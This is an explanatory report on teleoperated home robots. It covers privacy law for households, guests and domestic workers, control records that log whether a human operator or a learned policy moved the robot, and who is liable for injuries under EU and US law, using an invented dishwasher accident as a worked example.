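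Domestic workers are in the weakest position. A nanny or a carer can't leave when the robot arrives, and she may fear for her job if she objects. The robot's video may show her employer how long she rested, and it may help train a machine that does part of her work. If she lives in the home, the customer could also give the robot access to her bedroom by ticking a box in a booking form. The fair solution is to schedule the robot outside the worker's hours where possible, let only her decide whether it may enter her room, and bar the employer from using the footage to judge her. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study people near the robot, and suggest that knowing about a filter might not be enough to put those people at ease.

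### What privacy law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to a service offered to people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It also has to explain what it collects and how long it keeps it, collect no more than it needs, and delete data on request in many circumstances.

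The contract to clean a flat could justify the live view, since the operator can't clean without seeing. It is a much weaker basis for training on the video, because the company could delete the recording once the flat is clean. Consent is also doubtful if the customer can't get the cleaning without it, since the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Tau's current compulsory recording would therefore be hard to defend in Europe. A worker's consent may not be freely given either, because she depends on the employer who asks for it.

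The GDPR exempts people who handle data purely for household purposes, which probably covers a customer who uses the robot only for chores. The company gets no such exemption, so it must tell guests how it uses their data, even though it has never met them. The GDPR may also apply to trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether a company must treat a particular model as personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract that data from it.

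California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see and delete their personal information and to stop its sale. It requires notice when a company collects data, but generally not an adult's consent. It covers only businesses that have more than roughly $26.6 million in yearly revenue or trade data on a large scale. According to SecurityLab, Tau had raised $2.6 million when it launched, and a couple of hundred cleanings at $100 or less bring in at most about $20,000. The act therefore probably doesn't apply to Tau yet. If it doesn't, the right to have a video deleted depends on the company's own terms, which it can change.

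A guest with a legal right to have her images deleted would still have trouble using it. The company must find the images before it can delete them, and if it has promised never to match faces, it can't use hers to search. She would have to give it the address and the hour of her visit, and perhaps describe her clothes. This is an argument for deleting video by default, so that people don't have to find out about it and ask.

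A separate California law covers sound and forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Tau keeps its microphones off, so it does not have to ask each guest for consent.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects identifiers such as a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation. A robot that scanned 20 party guests without their written consent could still cost the company $20,000 to $100,000. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which recognised family members' faces, wasn't on sale in Illinois because of this law, according to TechRadar.

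Ian Stewart, a privacy litigator writing for the insurance-claims association CLM, expects lawsuits over home robots that scan faces and analyse how people walk. He points to nine class actions filed in May 2026 against companies including Google, Amazon and Apple over AI voiceprints. His prediction is plausible for a robot that recognises its owners, because it also has to scan strangers to tell them apart from the owners. It is less convincing for ordinary video, because the act excludes photographs and doesn't list a person's walk among its identifiers. A company can record a guest's face for years without breaking the act, as long as no software turns the face into a template.

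Stewart also discusses the federal rule on children's online privacy, which requires verifiable parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. He doubts that current technology can meet this requirement consistently in a home. About 20 states have their own privacy laws, but he argues that none was written with continuous video and mapping of private rooms in mind, or guests who never consented.

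### Comparing a remote operator with a human cleaner

Defenders of teleoperated robots can reply that people already let strangers into their homes to clean. A cleaner sees letters from the clinic, hears phone calls and may have a key. She can also steal a ring, which an operator in another building can't do. With Tau, an adult stays at home throughout, while many customers leave a cleaner alone for hours. This is a strong argument where the live view is concerned. A single operator in a supervised room, with filtered video and a log of where she steered the robot, could well intrude less than a cleaner does.

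However, the customer can meet the cleaner, ask her to leave the study alone and stop hiring her. The customer usually can't choose the robot's operator or see who it is, and with Tau's microphones off, can't ask the operator to look away. Butler and colleagues suggest that distance makes the relationship more anonymous and less personal, which may increase people's concerns. They cite the robotics company Willow Garage, which ended a project with robots steered by online gig workers partly because of privacy concerns. Companies could make the relationship more personal by assigning regular operators and introducing them by name.

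The argument doesn't hold for recordings. A cleaner forgets most of what she sees and can't show a colleague exactly what was on a kitchen counter three years earlier. She also doesn't give her employer a perpetual licence to recordings of the customer's rooms. An offer in New York shows that the camera causes this problem, whoever does the cleaning. *Startup offers free home cleaning* reports that the Shift app sends professional human cleaners to homes free of charge if the cleaners can record the work for robot training. Shift's terms also try to exclude liability for theft, damage and injury. Its customers face much the same risks as Tau's.

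A service could make the comparison fair by keeping video only long enough to handle complaints and accidents, and by asking separately for permission to train on it. Customers who refuse would probably pay more, and the price difference would show them how much the company values the footage.

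## Recording who or what was in control

A company that deletes household video after a few weeks must still be able to establish who or what was moving the robot's arm when someone got hurt. People in the room often can't tell, and the operator may misremember when she gave up control. She and her employer also each have a reason to blame the other.

Two staged accidents illustrate how much an investigation can depend on recorded data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out two mishaps among shelves and boxes in a Bristol laboratory. One volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, which senses the wearer's muscle activity and helps move his arms. Two investigators who didn't know the script interviewed the volunteers and then examined the exoskeleton's recorder, which stored 12 values once a second.

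In the more serious mishap, a box fell on the wearer's face. Every value in the recorder had dropped to zero at that moment, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were less certain about an earlier scuffle, in which a co-worker fell and claimed that the wearer had pushed him. The exoskeleton's arms hadn't moved at the time, which was evidence against a push, but a fault had kept the recorder from storing the muscle readings, which were the wearer's input to the exoskeleton. A household robot that stores only its arm's movements would likewise leave investigators without a record of the commands behind those movements.

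### What the record has to contain

A control record is a time-stamped log of who or what commanded the robot at each moment. It has to record the input from each person or policy separately from what the motors did. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) makes this distinction mathematically for shared control. If the robot only proposes an action, for instance, a person may accept it or carry out her own instead, so the same movement can come from different decisions.

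| Field | What the robot stores |
| --- | --- |
| Mode | Who or what controls each arm and the base: policy, operator, blend or fallback |
| Operator's code | A number that stands for the person, with her name in a separate file |
| Human command | What the operator's controls sent, and when |
| Policy command | The movement the policy asked for, its plan number, and the time of the images behind it |
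| Executed command | What the motors received |
| Blending weight | The operator's share of a blended command, from 0 to 1 |
| Policy version | The exact network and control software |
| Connection delay | The delay in each direction |
| Alarms | The type of alarm, and how the robot reacted |
| Operator's screen | The messages on display, and which video frame she saw |

If the operator only gives advice, the robot should instead log its question, her answer and what it did with the answer.

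Every log entry needs to be timed against the same clock. If the clock at the operator's station runs two tenths of a second fast, a stop command sent just before an injury will appear to come after it. The company can measure the difference between the clocks at the start of each session and record it in the log.

The record takes little storage. A command for two arms with seven joints each needs 14 numbers. At 4 bytes a number, the human, policy and executed commands together take 168 bytes, so a whole entry might take 200. At 50 entries a second, an hour of recording would take 36 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of high-definition video.

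### An invented accident

Suppose a robot is emptying a dishwasher and has a fork in its left gripper. Its policy plans one second of motion at a time, in 50 steps. The arm moves at half a metre a second, and signals between the robot and the operator take 0.2 seconds in each direction. Because of a bug in the control software, a takeover interrupts the old plan without deleting it. The times below are in seconds on the shared clock.

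| Time | What happens | Entry in the control record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | The policy starts to lift the fork and swing it left to the drawer | Mode: policy. Plan 881, from images at 0.0 |
| 0.2 | The gripper catches on the rack and the arm holds still | Alarm: arm stuck. Plan 881 interrupted after step 10 |
| 4.0 | The operator takes over | Mode: operator 17. Weight: 1 |
| 11.5 | She works the arm free | Executed command matches human command |
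| 11.9 | A child walks into the camera's view | Video frame number only |
| 12.0 | The operator hands back control | Screen: "Old plan deleted", frame from 11.8 |
| 12.2 | The hand-back reaches the robot, and the arm swings left | Mode: policy. Weight: 0. Plan 881, step 11 |
| 12.3 | The robot's software detects the child | Alarm: person close. Reaction: message to operator |
| 12.5 | The policy finishes a new plan, which moves the arm right | Plan 882, from images at 12.2. Waiting |
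| 12.8 | The operator presses stop | Human command: stop |
| 12.9 | The fork cuts the child's cheek | Contact. Plan 881, step 45 |
| 13.0 | The stop command reaches the robot | Mode: stopped |

The policy had full control when the fork cut the child, but the plan numbers show that the arm was carrying out a plan the policy had made almost 13 seconds earlier, for a scene that had since changed. The policy's new plan would have moved the fork away from the child, so the fault lies in the software that should have deleted the old plan at the takeover. An investigator who had only the mode and the blending weight would blame the policy instead. The record also identifies the software version, so that same evening the company can stop every other robot that runs it.

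The investigator can use the operator's code to find out whom to interview, and the screen entry largely clears her of blame. When she handed back control, her screen showed that the old plan was gone, and the child wasn't yet in view. She quickly pressed stop, 0.7 seconds after the child appeared.

The delay matters less than one might expect. Without it, she would have seen the child at 11.9 and her stop would have taken effect at 12.6. But her hand-back would also have taken effect sooner, at 12.0, and the fork would have covered the same 35 centimetres by 12.7, leaving the arm a tenth of a second to brake.

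The alarm entry is worse for the maker because it shows that the robot detected the child when the fork still had 30 centimetres to go, but only sent a message. If the robot had slowed down by itself, the leftover plan might have done no harm.

*AUDITA* (2026) draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from workplaces. In every accident where several things had gone wrong, all of them were needed to cause the harm. Seven accidents involved a robot that started unexpectedly during maintenance, which was also the most common pattern in an earlier analysis of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States.

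If the company had kept only the video, the investigator would see the arm come free, swing left and hit the child. She couldn't tell whether the operator steered it there, let go too early or handed back control properly. She also couldn't tell whether the policy had just chosen that swing or the robot was still carrying out an earlier one. The alarm, the misleading message and the late stop command would be missing from the record. The operator could claim that the robot moved by itself, the maker could claim that the operator steered it, and the video would fit both accounts.

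The full record shows what was on the operator's screen, but not where she was looking. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which deals with software agents, warns that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation, because the models' choices are partly random. Many robot policies also start each plan from random numbers. The robot should store those numbers, and the company should archive each policy version, or engineers who rerun the policy may get a different movement.

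### Accident recorders for robots

The idea of a flight recorder for robots comes from Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that a continuous record of sensor readings and internal states would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. They left much of the detail for later, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which took up the proposal, listed open questions about what data to record, how often to record it, and how to protect privacy.

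Prototype recorders were built for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The fields include each motor's target and actual positions and the robot's decisions with reasons for them, but a maker can leave all of these out.

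The draft would be a poor fit for the dishwasher accident. It has no dedicated field for the control mode and doesn't separate human from policy commands, although makers can add their own fields. It suggests recording motor values every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 by default. The critical error, the leftover swing, lasted 0.7 seconds before the injury, so a reading every 2 seconds would have about a one in three chance of catching it. The draft was written for slower social robots and is open to corrections, so these gaps are a reason to extend it rather than start again.

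Aircraft recorders are a good model for the missing fields. Winfield and colleagues write that early recorders, from 1958, stored little more than navigation data and the pilots' control movements. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 values, including the autopilot's settings, so investigators can compare what the pilots did with what the automation was set to do.

A control record should cover more than the last few seconds before an accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds. In 2022 the American road-safety agency NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit vehicles at emergency scenes or roadworks. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, so anyone who checked only the mode at impact would have blamed the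 driver alone. In the dishwasher accident, the harmful plan dated from almost 13 seconds before the injury, so a recorder that kept only the last 10 seconds would have missed the plan's origin. A home robot can easily keep the control record for the whole visit.

Law and formal standards are moving towards more logging, but not necessarily towards recording who or what was in control. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The text on EUR-Lex requires a five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions, and one year of data on the safety decisions of certain self-evolving machines. "Intervention" here seems to mean a change to the machine, not an operator's correction. Both logs exist only to prove compliance to the authorities, so an injured child's family may get nothing from them.

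The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically log events that help identify risks (European Commission's *Article 12*). *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that logging can support human oversight but doesn't satisfy the Act's separate duty to provide it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard, covers the storage, protection and privacy of such logs. The German engineering association VDE describes another logging standard that prescribes no fixed format, so a company could probably comply without distinguishing human commands from policy commands in its logs.

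Stanford HAI's *Should self driving cars and care bots all come black box recorders* describes a proposal that relies on insurers, courts and customers to demand recorders, rather than on a government mandate. Insurers seem the most likely of the three to succeed, since households rarely think about evidence until they need it.

### Who keeps the record, and how to do without the footage

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says flight recorders are credible because they are independent of the airline, which neither seals them nor controls who opens them. A log written by a company's own software is more like a logbook kept by the crew. The paper suggests using the company's log to show who authorised what, and a secure chip from another manufacturer to confirm which software wrote the log.

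Tampering is easier to detect if each entry is chained to the one before. The robot computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone later changes the mode at 12.2 from "policy" to "operator", that fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that already works like this. Each entry in its ledger holds the actor, the action, the time and a fingerprint of the robot's complete state before and after. The checksum in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard can reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so a forger can recompute it.

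A company that controls the whole chain could still recompute every fingerprint or delete the last minute of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that, after a break-in, a cut-off log can be detected only if copies are held elsewhere. The simplest solution for a home is to send the latest fingerprint and a count of the entries to the customer's phone and the company's insurer every few seconds. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the home. *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain – ROS 2 Interface* (2023) connects remotely steered robots to a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations hold jointly, but that seems more than a cleaning visit needs.

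Keeping footage is harder to justify. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging everything, ideally including lossless sensor recordings, because an engineer can't take it all in during a live run. But it also proposes replaying the robot's posture as a 3D reconstruction, which needs only joint positions, so an investigator could see how the arm moved without seeing the room around it.

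She would still need video to see when the child came into view. The robot could encrypt the video of each visit with its own key and put a fingerprint of every frame in the control record. If nobody reports an accident or complaint within 30 days, the company destroys the key, which makes every copy of the video unreadable, including backups. However, *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that deleting a key derived from a master key achieves nothing if someone can derive it again. If there was an accident, the company keeps only the minutes around it, and the fingerprints prove that nobody has edited the footage.

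The company should keep the control record itself for as long as someone could still bring a claim. The record reveals when the robot was in the family's home and how each operator worked, so the company should store operators' names separately from their codes and log everyone who opens the record.

### Telling the household who is in control

A record of who or what was in control helps after an accident, but people at home also want to know at the time. Erin Relford argues in an IAPP article that uncertainty about who is in control matters most when a person and a robot have to coordinate their movements. Someone who waves at the robot to let her pass can expect a remote operator to understand, but a learned policy may keep the robot moving.

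1X signals remote control by lighting up NEO's ear rings, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. The website Humanoid Guide reports that the rings also signal attention and battery level. A guest would have to know what the lights mean, and 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), doesn't mention the rings.

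Colour meanings also differ between makers. Manual mode is orange on the robots in Engineered Arts' *Head LEDs*, blue in Universal Robots' *Light Ring* and cyan in Discover Robotics' *States of AIRBOT Play*. Green means automatic mode at Universal Robots, but at Discover Robotics it means the arm accepts outside commands, which can include a person's keystrokes.

Evidence on whether people notice such lights on home robots seems to be lacking. In the closest comparison, Portnoff and colleagues tested the small light beside a laptop's webcam in 2015. Fewer than half of the people working on the computer noticed it come on, as did about one in twenty of those doing a paper task in front of the same laptop. A ring on a moving robot's head is larger, but people at home are often in another room or looking elsewhere. Those who notice the light also have to know what it means.

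An app notice can use plain words and leave a dated record. NEO's owners already approve operator sessions in an app, according to The Jerusalem Post, but a notice on the owner's phone doesn't reach a babysitter. In *La Agente Óptima*, the laboratory robot's software always reports who has to act next, so that nobody thinks the robot is working when it is waiting for help. A home robot's app could similarly show "working alone", "waiting for an operator" or "operator steering".

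Speech reaches everyone within earshot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts that when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a voice announced, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building". Speech is the clearest of the three signals and the best choice for the start of a session. If a robot needs a 10-second correction six times an hour, spoken announcements would become tiresome, and a light with a single meaning and a short tone would be enough. None of these signals protects anyone from a fast movement. In the dishwasher accident, the light would have changed only 0.7 seconds before the fork reached the child.

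### Demonstration videos

Buyers face the same uncertainty before a robot ever enters their home. The NESS (2025) advises viewers of any robot demonstration to ask whether the robot is acting autonomously, following a pre-programmed routine or copying a person. The video often won't help them. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos by six makers:

| Label in the video or on the maker's page | Videos |
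| --- | --- |
| Autonomous | 3, all by Figure |
| Partly labelled | 1, by AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5: three by Boston Dynamics, one each by Unitree and UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1, by 1X |

None of the ten videos stated when a person was steering. Ten is a small sample, and a missing label doesn't mean that someone was steering. Unitree does label some of its posts as fully autonomous, but a label is only the maker's claim.

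Labelling only the autonomous scenes leaves viewers to work out that a person controlled the robot in the others. The reviewer Marques Brownlee said that almost everything in the Journal's test of NEO was teleoperated, but that 1X had labelled the two autonomous scenes, in which NEO opened the door and put away dishes. Børnich replied that every action portrayed as AI was completely autonomous. Both statements can be true, and a casual viewer could still believe that NEO did all of its chores without a remote operator.

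Figure gives more detail about human intervention. In September 2026 it reported that broad pretraining had raised its robot's success rate from 9 to 56 percent across 30 homes the robot had never seen. It counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. This tells buyers how Figure treated safety interventions, though they would also want to know about any help given for other reasons.

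A company that keeps a control record could answer the question without extra work. It could show the logged control mode in a corner of the video, along with the playback speed and the number of attempts, so viewers would see each takeover as it happened.

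## Deciding who answers for harm

A complete control record can show that the robot drove the fork into the child's cheek because it was following a leftover plan. Liability law determines who has to pay for the stitches, and the family needs a different legal argument for each party it might sue.

### The legal route to each party

The remote operator is liable if she was negligent. The family has to show that she owed the child a duty of care, that she was less careful than a reasonable operator would have been, and that her carelessness caused the injury. The duty is easy to establish, because anyone who steers a metal arm around people has to take reasonable care not to hit them. Causation is often harder to prove, because the operator's carelessness didn't cause the cut if an attentive operator would also have been too late to prevent it.

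Few remote operators could pay for a serious injury, so the family will usually sue the operator's employer. In most countries an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In Germany, however, an employer can escape this kind of claim by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. An employer can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it schedules twelve-hour shifts. It generally isn't liable for the negligence of independent contractors. That gives companies a reason to hire freelance operators, although courts consider who actually controls the work as well as what the contract says.

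The maker answers for defects in the robot. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a loose joint in one robot, from a design defect, which affects every robot of that type. Software that fails to delete old plans has a design defect. The maker can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger. If another company developed the policy, that company can be liable for defects in the policy, just as a parts supplier can be liable for defects in a part.

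The customer may be liable too, for example if a parent leaves a toddler alone with a working robot. If the injured person was careless herself, courts usually reduce her compensation in proportion to her fault. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, give a careless claimant nothing in an ordinary negligence case.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *liability for defective products*, 2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*). Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky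 (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, so a learned policy counts. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective robot safe. A maker that designs a robot able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if the robot learned it by itself.

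Makers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can send updates. If a company retrains its policy in the robot's third year and the new version starts handling cutlery dangerously, the company is responsible. A large enough change legally makes the robot a new product. An update that taught a vacuuming robot to cook would probably count if the maker's original risk assessment hadn't foreseen it, because cooking brings new hazards.

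The rules on evidence may help families most. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a layperson can understand. A log with 50 entries a second might therefore have to become a readable timeline. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
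- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The Directive leaves a gap when a company never records who was in control, because the company can't disclose a log that doesn't exist. Missing logging equipment counts as a breach of safety rules only where other law requires the equipment, and current logging rules may not require a robot to distinguish human commands from policy commands. If they don't, the family would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. A judge could reasonably hold the missing record against the company, but the Directive doesn't guarantee it.

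Claimants have three years from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the robot entered the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A company could sensibly keep its control records for that long. At 36 megabytes an hour, ten years of weekly one-hour visits take up about 19 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory card.

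Compensation covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A broken wine glass is covered, and Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. Damage to the robot itself isn't covered, and neither is an invasion of privacy, for which people have to use data-protection law.

### Whether the operator is part of the product

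The Directive treats a "related service" as a component of the product, although it doesn't apply to services as such. A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions and that the maker supplies or consents to. The Directive's examples are live traffic data for a navigation system, health monitoring, temperature control for a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that controls other products.

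A remote operator fits part of this definition well. NEO can't do some chores without one, 1X supplies her, and her commands reach the robot over a digital connection. Related services are included because they determine a product's safety as much as its physical parts do, and that reason applies to her too. But all four examples can run without a person making each decision, and a plumber who gives advice over a video call isn't obviously providing a digital service just because his words travel over the internet.

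Most likely, the operator's control software and the rules for transferring control would count as components of the robot, while her own judgement would count as a service under national negligence law. No court can have settled this yet, because the new rules don't apply until next week.

Whether a remote operator's work counts as a component of the robot or as an ordinary service matters most if she works for a separate company. If it is a component, a family may only have to show that the robot and operator together were less safe than the public can expect, without proving that she was careless. Her employer could then be liable as the maker of a defective component, and it couldn't exclude that liability by contract. If her work is an ordinary service, the family has to prove negligence without the help of the new presumptions.

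Even then, the operator's mistake doesn't by itself free the maker from liability. Lapses in an operator's attention are foreseeable, so a robot may be defective if a single lapse leads it to injure someone. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the maker still owes the injured person full compensation, but it can try to recover part of it from the operator's employer afterwards.

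A second EU law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made negligence claims involving AI easier. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. For home robots, reviving the law would matter mainly in claims against operators and their employers, because the Product Liability Directive already covers makers fairly well.

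### American state law, and the cases so far

In the United States, state law governs most liability for injuries. The new disclosure rules bring Europeans closer to the broad rights American claimants already have to obtain a company's documents before trial. The tests for a design defect vary by state. In California, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the claimant to propose a reasonable alternative design. That would be easy in the fork accident, because the robot could have slowed down when it detected the child.

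Ian Stewart, the litigator who wrote about home robots for CLM, expects trouble with the word "design" and asks what a claimant is challenging if the robot's neural network keeps rewriting itself. This is a smaller problem if the policy changes only when the company retrains it and sends out a new version, because the version number in the control record identifies the design on the day of the accident. His objection is stronger for a robot that keeps learning in the home without saving its earlier states. He thinks failure to warn may be the most immediately useful claim, for instance if nobody told the buyer that the robot can't reliably tell a child from an adult.

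The difference between a product and a service matters in America too. In 2008 a California appeals court held that a gym member hurt by an exercise machine couldn't use strict product liability against the gym, because she was mainly paying for a fitness service. Tau could make a similar argument, since its customers pay for cleaning and never buy the robot. The argument is weaker for Tau than for the gym, because Tau makes its own robots, but a court might still accept it, and a family would then have to prove negligence. The argument would fail in the EU, because the Directive covers companies that make a product for their own use and applies from the product's first commercial use, even if nobody sells it.

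There seems to be no American judgment yet on an injury by a household robot under shared control. The closest cases of 2026 concern other matters. In July, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot had repeatedly struck and injured a woman. It also reported that a New Jersey man planned to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company over a robot that allegedly hit him on his bike. *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued* (Popa, 2026) described a $12,000 claim by a San Francisco host who says that a startup rented her home under false pretences to test household robots.

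Stewart expects the first serious home-robot case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with fights over the company's data and claims that the user failed to supervise. In one such lawsuit, a driver using Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman who stood beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In a comparable robot case, a remote operator's employer could face the driver's share.

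Congress could replace some of this variety with a national rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Lawmakers proposed more AI safeguards in the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

### The fork accident with one fact changed

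In the accident described earlier, the maker is clearly the main party at fault, because its software followed a leftover plan and gave the operator wrong information. The answer is less obvious if the facts change. We assume here that the maker and the operator's employer are separate companies, because a single company would pay in nearly every version.

| Changed fact | Who probably pays | Hard point |
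| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator looked away | Maker | Whether looking would have helped |
| Picture arrived late | Maker | Whether a slow connection counts as a lost one |
| Policy made a bad new plan after hand-back | Maker, and the policy's developer if separate | Whether one mistake makes a policy defective |
| No operator was free | Operator's employer, and probably the maker | How quickly someone had to answer |
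| Parent overrode a no-go rule | Maker, with a share for the parent in some American states | Whether the parent's fault affects the child's claim |

In the first version the software bug remains, but the operator looks at her phone and never presses stop. Her lapse was careless, but it didn't cause the injury, because even her quick reaction in the original accident came too late. If the child had been in view for two seconds before the hand-back, an attentive operator would have kept control, and the distracted operator's employer would be liable alongside the maker. The family might still struggle to prove that she looked away, since the control record doesn't show where she was looking.

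In the other versions, there is no bug and the accident has a different cause. In all of them, the robot still fails to slow down when it detects the child, and that failure alone is a good argument for a design defect.

Suppose the operator is steering when congested Wi-Fi delays her picture by 1.5 seconds. At half a metre a second, the fork moves 75 centimetres before she can see the child. She isn't negligent if her display gave no sign of the delay. The maker isn't responsible for the internet provider's failings either, but under the Directive a robot can be defective if it doesn't stay safe when it loses its connection. The Directive doesn't mention slow connections, but the same reasoning should apply, because a robot that measures the delay can slow its arm. If her screen showed the delay and she carried on at full speed, her employer will probably have to pay as well.

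If the policy makes a bad new plan after a proper hand-back, the maker may argue that every learned policy makes mistakes and that this one makes fewer than people do. That could persuade a court if the robot had dropped a sock, but it is less convincing if the robot was moving a fork near a child's face, where the public can expect it to slow down whatever its policy plans. The Directive also lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though member states may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use here because researchers already know that policies fail in half-finished scenes.

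If a separate company developed the policy, it would be liable together with the maker, and the family could claim the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the robot's design or the maker's instructions, for example if the maker had installed a laundry policy in a kitchen robot. It is less clear who should pay if the service company has since retrained the policy on its operators' corrections. The maker remains responsible for the result if it authorised the retraining. If it didn't, and the retraining substantially changed the risk, the service company counts as the maker of the changed robot.

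Suppose that the fork sticks, nobody answers the robot's call, and after a minute the robot pulls it free by itself and hits the child. The operators did nothing wrong, but their employer may have been negligent in hiring too few of them. There is no accepted standard for how fast a company must answer such a call, so the company's own figures would be the best evidence. In the earlier example with five operators for 20 robots, about a third of calls would go unanswered for more than a minute. A company that knew this also knew that its robots would often be acting alone. The robot's maker would have to explain why the robot tried again instead of keeping still.

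In the last version, a rule keeps the robot out of the kitchen while the child is at home, and the parent overrides it to get the dishes done. Only the parent was careless. The Directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for a parent, so the maker of a defective robot should owe the child the full amount and would have to make a separate claim against the parent. In California, each party pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and other non-financial harm. Suppose the medical bills are $5,000, the pain and scarring are valued at $45,000, and the jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the parent. The company would owe the child all of the medical bills and 80 percent of the $45,000, for a total of $41,000. If the robot had no defect, the child might have a claim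 only against the parent.

The maker's responsibility for harm also depends on how it designed the rule. Parents will predictably override a restriction that they can remove with one tap, so the maker should have the robot move more slowly in the kitchen when they do.

### What contracts can and cannot limit

A company's contract can bind the customer, but it normally can't take away the rights of a visiting child who never agreed to it. In the EU, it can't limit liability under the Directive even towards the customer. In the US, the rules vary by state. California courts enforce some waivers of ordinary negligence, for example at gyms, but not of gross negligence. Under the commercial code that nearly all states have adopted, a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair.

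1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the amount of the deposit, including for negligence. These terms govern pre-orders, when the customer doesn't yet have a robot that could hurt anyone. 1X acknowledges in them that some states don't allow such limits. At the time of purchase, 1X presents separate terms of sale that buyers must accept. A customer should look there for any cap on injury claims, any duty to supervise the robot, and any promise by the customer to cover claims from guests.

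Contracts can also keep a dispute out of court. The rental agreement for Moxie, a home robot for children, has an arbitration clause, so a private arbitrator hears a customer's claim, and a class-action waiver, so customers with the same complaint can't sue as a group. Arbitration is often confidential, so other families may never hear about a defect.

A maker can also try to define what its robot is for. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) state that its four-legged robot isn't intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. That helps the company if a customer uses Spot around children anyway. 1X can't make the same argument about NEO, because its pre-order terms restrict the robot to personal, domestic use, and many homes have children.

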